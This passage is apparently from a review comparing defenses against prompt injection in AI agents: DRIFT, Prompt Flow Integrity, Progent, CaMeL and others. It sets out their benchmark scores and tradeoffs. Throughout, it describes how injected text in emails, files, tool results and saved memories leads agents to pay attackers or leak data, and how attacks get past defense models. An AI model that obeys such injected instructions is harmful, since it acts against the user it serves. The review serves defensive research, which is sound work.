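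Policy-based designs are easier to adopt for a company that already has a working general-purpose agent. Split-model designs make more sense for a new agent with a narrow job, especially if a single wrong action would do serious harm. Shi and colleagues describe Progent as a complement to other defenses, and some researchers have combined elements of both designs.

### DRIFT: a plan that can give way

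DRIFT starts with a fixed plan and lets the agent depart from it under certain conditions. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads anything else, a model turns the user's request into the shortest sequence of tool calls likely to complete it. It also writes a checklist for the arguments of each call. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist would catch a booking from London to New York.
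2. When the agent proposes a call, a validator compares it with the sequence and the checklist. If they match, the call runs.
3. If the agent wants a tool that isn't next in the sequence, a model classifies the tool as "read," "write" or "execute." Reading an inbox is a read, updating a user's details is a write, and sending an email is an execute. The validator allows unplanned reads.
4. For an unplanned write or execute, a model judges whether the call fits the user's intention. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. If it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user.
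5. After each call, another model, the injection isolator, looks for instructions in the result that conflict with the user's request. A separate program removes them before the result enters the agent's memory.

The last step is meant to help with attacks that the plan can't stop, such as the hotel recommendation in a final answer. It also keeps an injection from staying in memory and affecting later decisions.

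Li, Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini.

| Parts in use | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Planner | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Planner and validator | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
| Isolator alone | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

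The second and third rows show a tradeoff between security and flexibility. A strict plan cut attack success sharply but lowered utility by about 20 percentage points. Letting the agent depart from the plan recovered about 15 of those points but more than doubled attack success. The strict plan did about as well as the flexible one on tasks with one or two calls, but much worse on tasks with three or more.

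The isolator brought attack success back down, but it is a model that must judge the attacker's text correctly. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore tested attacks aimed at it. A hand-written attack raised the overall success rate to only 2.05%, and one refined by automated search to 1.97%. In banking, the hand-written attack succeeded 7.64% of the time.

Shi and colleagues object that DRIFT lets a model approve changes to the rules without a software check like Progent's solver. DRIFT prompts the user only if its model flags a call as not fitting the request. If the user asked the agent to do the tasks in urgent emails, almost any emailed task might seem to fit.

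Allowing every unplanned read is also risky. Reading a private file does no harm by itself, but an injection could make the agent read one and include its contents in an email that was already part of the plan. The design would stop this only if the checklist restricted the body of the email or the isolator removed the injection first.

### Prompt Flow Integrity: asking before text becomes an instruction

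Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) divides the agent in two, as the dual-LLM pattern does. A trusted agent chooses the important actions and sees only references such as `#DATA0` in place of untrusted text. An untrusted agent reads that text and, unlike a quarantined model, may be able to use some tools, such as a web search or a calculator.

PFI's two agents have different access tokens, the digital keys that services such as Google Drive use to decide what a program may do. If the untrusted agent's token opens only a shared folder, for example, an attacker who hijacks that agent can't use it to reach the user's private files. Tool developers decide which tools are sensitive and which results to trust, and users can also choose what to trust. Conseca and Progent instead have a model write permissions for each request.

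PFI warns the user in two situations. One is when untrusted data is about to enter the final answer or a tool call that the untrusted agent isn't allowed to make. The warning shows the data, where it came from and where it will go. In the news example, the user could see the suspicious link before the email went to Alice.

The other situation is when the trusted agent needs to follow instructions in untrusted text. Kim and colleagues describe, for example, a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide online and follow it. The trusted agent has to request the text as instructions, and PFI asks the user whether to trust it. If the user agrees, the trusted agent reads the text directly.

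PFI could therefore handle the urgent emails that CaMeL has to refuse, but a careless approval could pass an injection to an agent with full access. The injection could use all of that access, although PFI would still check any untrusted data that the agent later handled by reference.

Kim and colleagues measured a "secure utility rate," the share of tasks that an agent completed while resisting attacks. They tested four models from 2024 on a version of AgentDojo adapted to include false information as well as injected instructions. PFI raised the average rate from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67%. On computer tasks from another benchmark, AgentBench, it raised the rate from 2.63% to 67.79%.

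No attack succeeded against PFI on either benchmark, but Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever PFI warned the user. The result therefore assumes that users would refuse every malicious request. PFI warned users an average of 1.49 times per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 times for an agent that asked about every tool call.

Kim and colleagues also report no false alarms, meaning that every warning involved untrusted data in a sensitive place. Under that definition, a warning about an accurate news summary counts as correct, but someone who sees many such warnings may start approving them without reading them.

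They also tested their own version of IsolateGPT, which produced only 0.04 warnings per task but let attacks through on 72.16% of AgentDojo tasks. Many of those attacks stayed within one app or relied on false information. IsolateGPT isn't designed to stop such attacks, which can do harm without any suspicious exchange between apps.

PFI still failed at some tasks the ordinary agent could do. Kim and colleagues examined 108 of these failures and found that about three quarters happened because the trusted agent misused the references or asked the untrusted agent badly formed questions. They suggest training models to work with references, which could recover some of the lost utility without showing the trusted agent any more of the attacker's text.

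## How the two families score on the same tests

Most published comparisons of CaMeL and Progent come from researchers who propose a rival defense. They choose the test and often the model, and their own system usually scores higher. Their results for the two older systems are still useful because they are independent of the teams that built those systems.

### All of AgentDojo with one small model

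*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, June 2026) contains the most direct comparison. Ma and Schmid's own system gives the agent reference numbers and short summaries instead of sensitive data, and uses a separate program to check every action that affects the outside world. They tested CaMeL and Progent by connecting each system's released code to AgentDojo through an adapter, software that translates between the two. They ran every defense on the same 629 attack cases, with one style of injected text, and the same 97 tasks without an attack. All the tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

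| Defense | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| DRIFT | 2.4% | 52.8% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL let no attacks through, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Progent let 24 attacks through (3.82%) and completed 59 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. The agent with no defense completed 68.

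The small differences in the table mean little, because a hosted model doesn't give identical results every time. When Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw again with the same settings, its utility without an attack was 56.7% instead of 60.8%. Progent, DRIFT and SecureClaw differ by less than that in the last column. CaMeL is about 30 points behind them, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

### Progent with hand-written and generated policies

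In March, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) had compared the two systems by a different method in *Agent-Sentry*. Their defense learns an agent's normal behavior from records of earlier runs, so they tested it on recordings. They kept 670 runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn: 126 in which an agent had completed the user's task, and 544 in which an attack had succeeded. They passed the recorded tool calls through Progent to see which it would refuse.

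Progent allowed 93.7% of the harmless runs and stopped 88.4% of the attacks. CaMeL writes its own program, so it can't replay another agent's calls. Sequeira and Iqbal instead ran it live on the same tasks with GPT-4o mini. It stopped 99.3% of the attacks, had a utility of 31.0%, and took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.26 for Progent.

The two utility figures measure different things. Progent's comes from replaying recordings of harmless tasks that an agent had already completed, so Progent only had to avoid interfering. CaMeL had to do the work itself, with a weak model. Replaying can also understate Progent's utility, because a live agent that meets a refusal may find another way to finish the task.

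Sequeira and Iqbal used one fixed policy per agent for all requests instead of generated policies. They took the policies for AgentDojo from Progent's release and wrote those for AgentDyn by hand. The results therefore provide some information about Progent's enforcer but none about how well a model guesses the permissions for a request.

The difference between fixed rules and rules written for each request matters for the paper's main criticism. On its own larger set of 5,380 recordings, Progent stopped 97.7% of the attacks but allowed only 69.2% of the harmless runs. The paper explains this using Lily White's email address. In some tasks, the user wants the agent to email her. In another, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells the agent to email her. A fixed list of recipients has to include her in both cases or in neither, but a policy model that wrote new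 rules for each request could allow her address only in the first case.

Sequeira and Iqbal report that their own system beats Progent on both measures, allowing 95.1% of harmless runs and stopping 94.3% of attacks. They tested it on the same recordings it had learned from, which they consider fair because whoever writes Progent's policies can also inspect the whole benchmark. On recordings it hadn't seen, the same version allowed 87.1% of harmless runs, fewer than Progent did, and stopped 93.2% of attacks.

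*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) followed in October with a test of generated policies. The paper describes a system that turns an organization's written policy into fixed rules on tool calls. Yu, Kim and Choi, who work for the company Corners, reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as both the agent and the policy model. They ran each of the 144 attack cases twice and each of the 16 user tasks three times without an attack.

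| Defense | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, generated policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent lowered utility when there was no attack by 16.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 31.2). The interval is wide because there were only 16 different tasks. The 8.3-point difference between Progent and NOMOS isn't statistically significant. Progent did somewhat better than the tool filter on all three measures, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' own comparison of the two.

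Yu and colleagues traced all 16 attacks that got past Progent to a few requests. Nine came from a request to pay a bill the same way as last month, and three from a request to pay the bill in a named file. The other four came from refund tasks in which the recipient's account was in the transaction history. None of these requests included the account number, so the policy model couldn't limit payments to the right account, and the policy allowed payments to the attacker's. Bob's address in the meeting notes posed the same problem.

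NOMOS blocked these attacks with a rule that lets the agent pay only accounts the user has named or paid before. The rule has the advantage of not depending on how the user words a request. But it also blocked the legitimate payment in the bill-file task, because the correct account number appeared only in the file.

Banking is a favorable setting for such a rule. Without an attack, NOMOS reduced utility on AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because users there often ask the agent to act on names and links it finds by reading. Yu and colleagues ran Progent only on banking, so their comparison doesn't show which system would do better on other tasks.

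These studies report that 3.8%, 5.6% and 11.6% of attacks get past Progent. Dividing each figure by the same study's rate with no defense removes most of the difference.

| Test | Success rate with no defense | Success rate with Progent | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Schmid, all of AgentDojo | 31.5% | 3.8% | 12% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking | 46.5% | 5.6% | 12% |
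| Sequeira and Iqbal, recordings | 100% | 11.6% | 12% |
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | 3% |

The rate with no defense is 100% in the third row because Sequeira and Iqbal kept only attacks that had worked. The close agreement among the first three rows must be partly luck, since the models, tasks and policies differed. Still, all three outside teams found that Progent failed to stop about one in eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while its designers found about one in 40. The designers used GPT-4o, which is stronger than GPT-4o mini, and their earlier tests had shown that weaker models write worse policies.

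### What CaMeL's hand-written policies add

CaMeL's score reflects the protection from both its fixed program and its policies on data. Garby and colleagues separated the two by running CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies off and then on, as a comparison for their own agent. Many attack runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did, out of a possible 432 in each row.

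| Model | Policies | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Without policies, fewer than 1% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Two of the five successful attacks were against the program described earlier that had a branch for every tool. With policies on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only a little over half as many tasks as it did without them.

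Few of AgentDojo's attacks test the policies, so these results may understate their value. The fixed program alone generally stops the attacks in 97 of the 144 cases, and even in the rest, the injections mostly try to trigger actions that the quarantined model can't take. A plausible invoice listing the attacker's account number would be a harder test of the policies, because the program would treat the number as an ordinary answer.

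Utility also drops on tasks other than banking and in systems other than CaMeL. Garby and colleagues cite a test of TypeGuard, which enforces similar rules through a programming language's type system. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers note that many of these tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow.

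Garby and colleagues' own agent recovers some of these tasks by letting the planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance, as it writes the program. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 tasks, and 2 of 432 attacks succeeded. Both successful attacks targeted a task in which the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without the advance approvals, the agent blocked the attack but couldn't do the user's task either, because the genuine file and the false one carry the same label.

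### Other attacks and other tools

AgentDojo's attacker can write only in the content that an agent reads. A defense that does well there can fail when the attacker can write in the user's prompt. Ma and Schmid also tested DRIFT against attacks of this kind, using Agent Security Bench. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against DRIFT, and 91.7% of the time against the undefended agent. On AgentDojo, the success rate against DRIFT had been 2.4%. DRIFT makes its plan from the user's prompt, so it was probably planning from text that the attacker had altered. Ma and Schmid didn't run CaMeL or Progent on this benchmark, but CaMeL's program and Progent's first policy also start from the user's prompt.

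The choice of tools also matters. AgentDojo has separate tools for reading a file, sending an email and making a payment. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a single tool that runs one shell command at a time, like the one many coding agents use. Its benchmark has 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a server, and 56 kinds of attack, such as stealing login keys or planting a malicious software package. The injected text may be in a file's name or contents, a configuration file, an archive or a command's output.

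Across 19 models without added defenses, these attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time according to a model that judged the runs, and 15.4% according to fixed program checks. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. On a subset of cases where attacks succeeded especially often, a stronger warning in the agent's instructions cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while models that screen text for unsafe content cut it only to about 44%. The warning works only if the agent's model obeys it, and its effect on utility varied a lot between models.

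Both families of defense have trouble protecting an agent whose only tool is a shell. A list of permitted tools would have one entry, because the same tool reads files, installs packages and sends data to other computers. A Progent rule would have to distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones by their text, and the same command can be written in many ways. CaMeL's interpreter could label a command's inputs and outputs, but one command can read several files and contact a server, and the interpreter can't track those steps. Developers could replace the shell with narrower tools, which would make the agent easier to protect but lose some of the flexibility that makes a shell useful.

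A benchmark can also be large and still contain only a few kinds of attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2026) classifies attacks by nine properties, each with two possible values. For instance, an attack may come from a trusted or an untrusted source, and it may arrive all at once or in several pieces. It may act immediately or wait for a condition, and it may change which tools the agent uses or only what it writes. Most of the nine benchmarks examined in the paper cover a small part of this range. Even together, they leave out 13% of the possible pairings of two properties.

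Chang and colleagues then used a model to give 40 of AgentDojo's office cases different combinations of properties. Some of the altered attacks succeeded where the originals had failed.

Several of these properties affect designs that track where data comes from. If the system trusts email from colleagues, its labels would stop a stranger's message but not the same text sent from a colleague's account. If an agent has long-term memory, an injection may get it to save a malicious rule, which it then treats as trusted guidance in a later session. Chang and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in tracking data within a session, but the agent also needs controls on what it stores and reuses. CaMeL's AgentDojo scores don't measure this risk, because the benchmark's attacks don't carry over from one request to the next.

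### Why one system gets several scores

CaMeL's utility varies in large part because of the model it runs on. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported 77% utility in their main configuration, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and losses of 3 to 32 points across six configurations. Ma and Schmid found a loss of 40 points with GPT-4o mini. Utility also depended on the model in the multi-agent tests described earlier. None of the models in these reruns is among the strongest available in late 2026, so CaMeL may reduce utility less today than these results suggest.

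Tests of the same system may also use different rules. Sequeira and Iqbal tested Progent with fixed policies, while Yu and colleagues used generated ones and say that the public code contains no hand-written policy files. CaMeL is much more useful and somewhat less secure without policies than with them.

The adapter that connects a defense to a benchmark can affect the score as much as the defense itself. SecureClaw's agent writes reference numbers where AgentDojo's scoring requires real names and addresses, so Ma and Schmid had software convert them first, which is reasonable because a real deployment would do the same. Without the conversion, SecureClaw's utility in the repeated test fell from 56.7% to 46.4%. Nobody has published a similar measurement for the adapters used with CaMeL and Progent. CaMeL may be especially sensitive to its adapter, since its planner needs the exact format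 of every tool's results.

Approval settings also affect the scores, because AgentDojo has no user to answer questions during a task. Counting every approval request as a refusal lowers CaMeL's utility, as Kolluri and colleagues complained. Approving every request can raise Progent's utility, but it removes Progent's main guarantee.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo can count a blocked call as a successful attack, so Shi and colleagues rescored one Slack attack by hand. When Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS with Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo reported an attack success rate of 10.5% on the Slack tasks, although NOMOS had blocked every malicious call. Garby and colleagues describe a similar case in the original CaMeL results, where an attack counted as successful because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word and the quotation contained the text the scoring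 program searched for.

Whether there is an attack can depend on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that says to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has been hijacked if the user asked for a summary, but it has done its job if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

### What a zero shows

CaMeL's zero out of 629 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% for attacks of the same kind, by the statistical method that Ma and Schmid use for their own results. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 629 cases combine a much smaller number of tasks and attacks and so aren't independent. Garby and colleagues account for this dependence by counting repeated runs of one case only once. In the 47 banking cases where a program for the user's task could also serve the attacker, CaMeL with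 its policies on blocked every attack that ran to the end with MiMo-v2.5. By their calculation, the true share it blocks could still be as low as 92.4%.

These calculations also assume that future attacks will resemble AgentDojo's stock injections, which don't target any particular defense and which some recent models resist without one.

A score of zero successful attacks can also leave out harm that the benchmark doesn't count. NOMOS had no successful attacks in its 288 banking cases, because no money reached the attacker's account. But in eight of them, the agent responded to an injection by paying someone else whom the user had paid before, for a total of $710. With Llama 3.3 70B, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 cases, for a total of $41,250. The user would still have lost this money.

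CaMeL should have low attack success rates on any test set because, if its interpreter works correctly, injected text can't add a tool call to the program, however it is worded. CaMeL's rate of zero on several hundred examples is a useful check that the software behaves as designed. Progent's enforcer offers similar assurance that calls forbidden by a policy will be blocked, but nothing comparable ensures that the policy itself is correct, as the unpaid bills in Yu and colleagues' test showed. A low attack success rate for Progent therefore depends on how often the policy model wrote a rule strict enough to block the attack.
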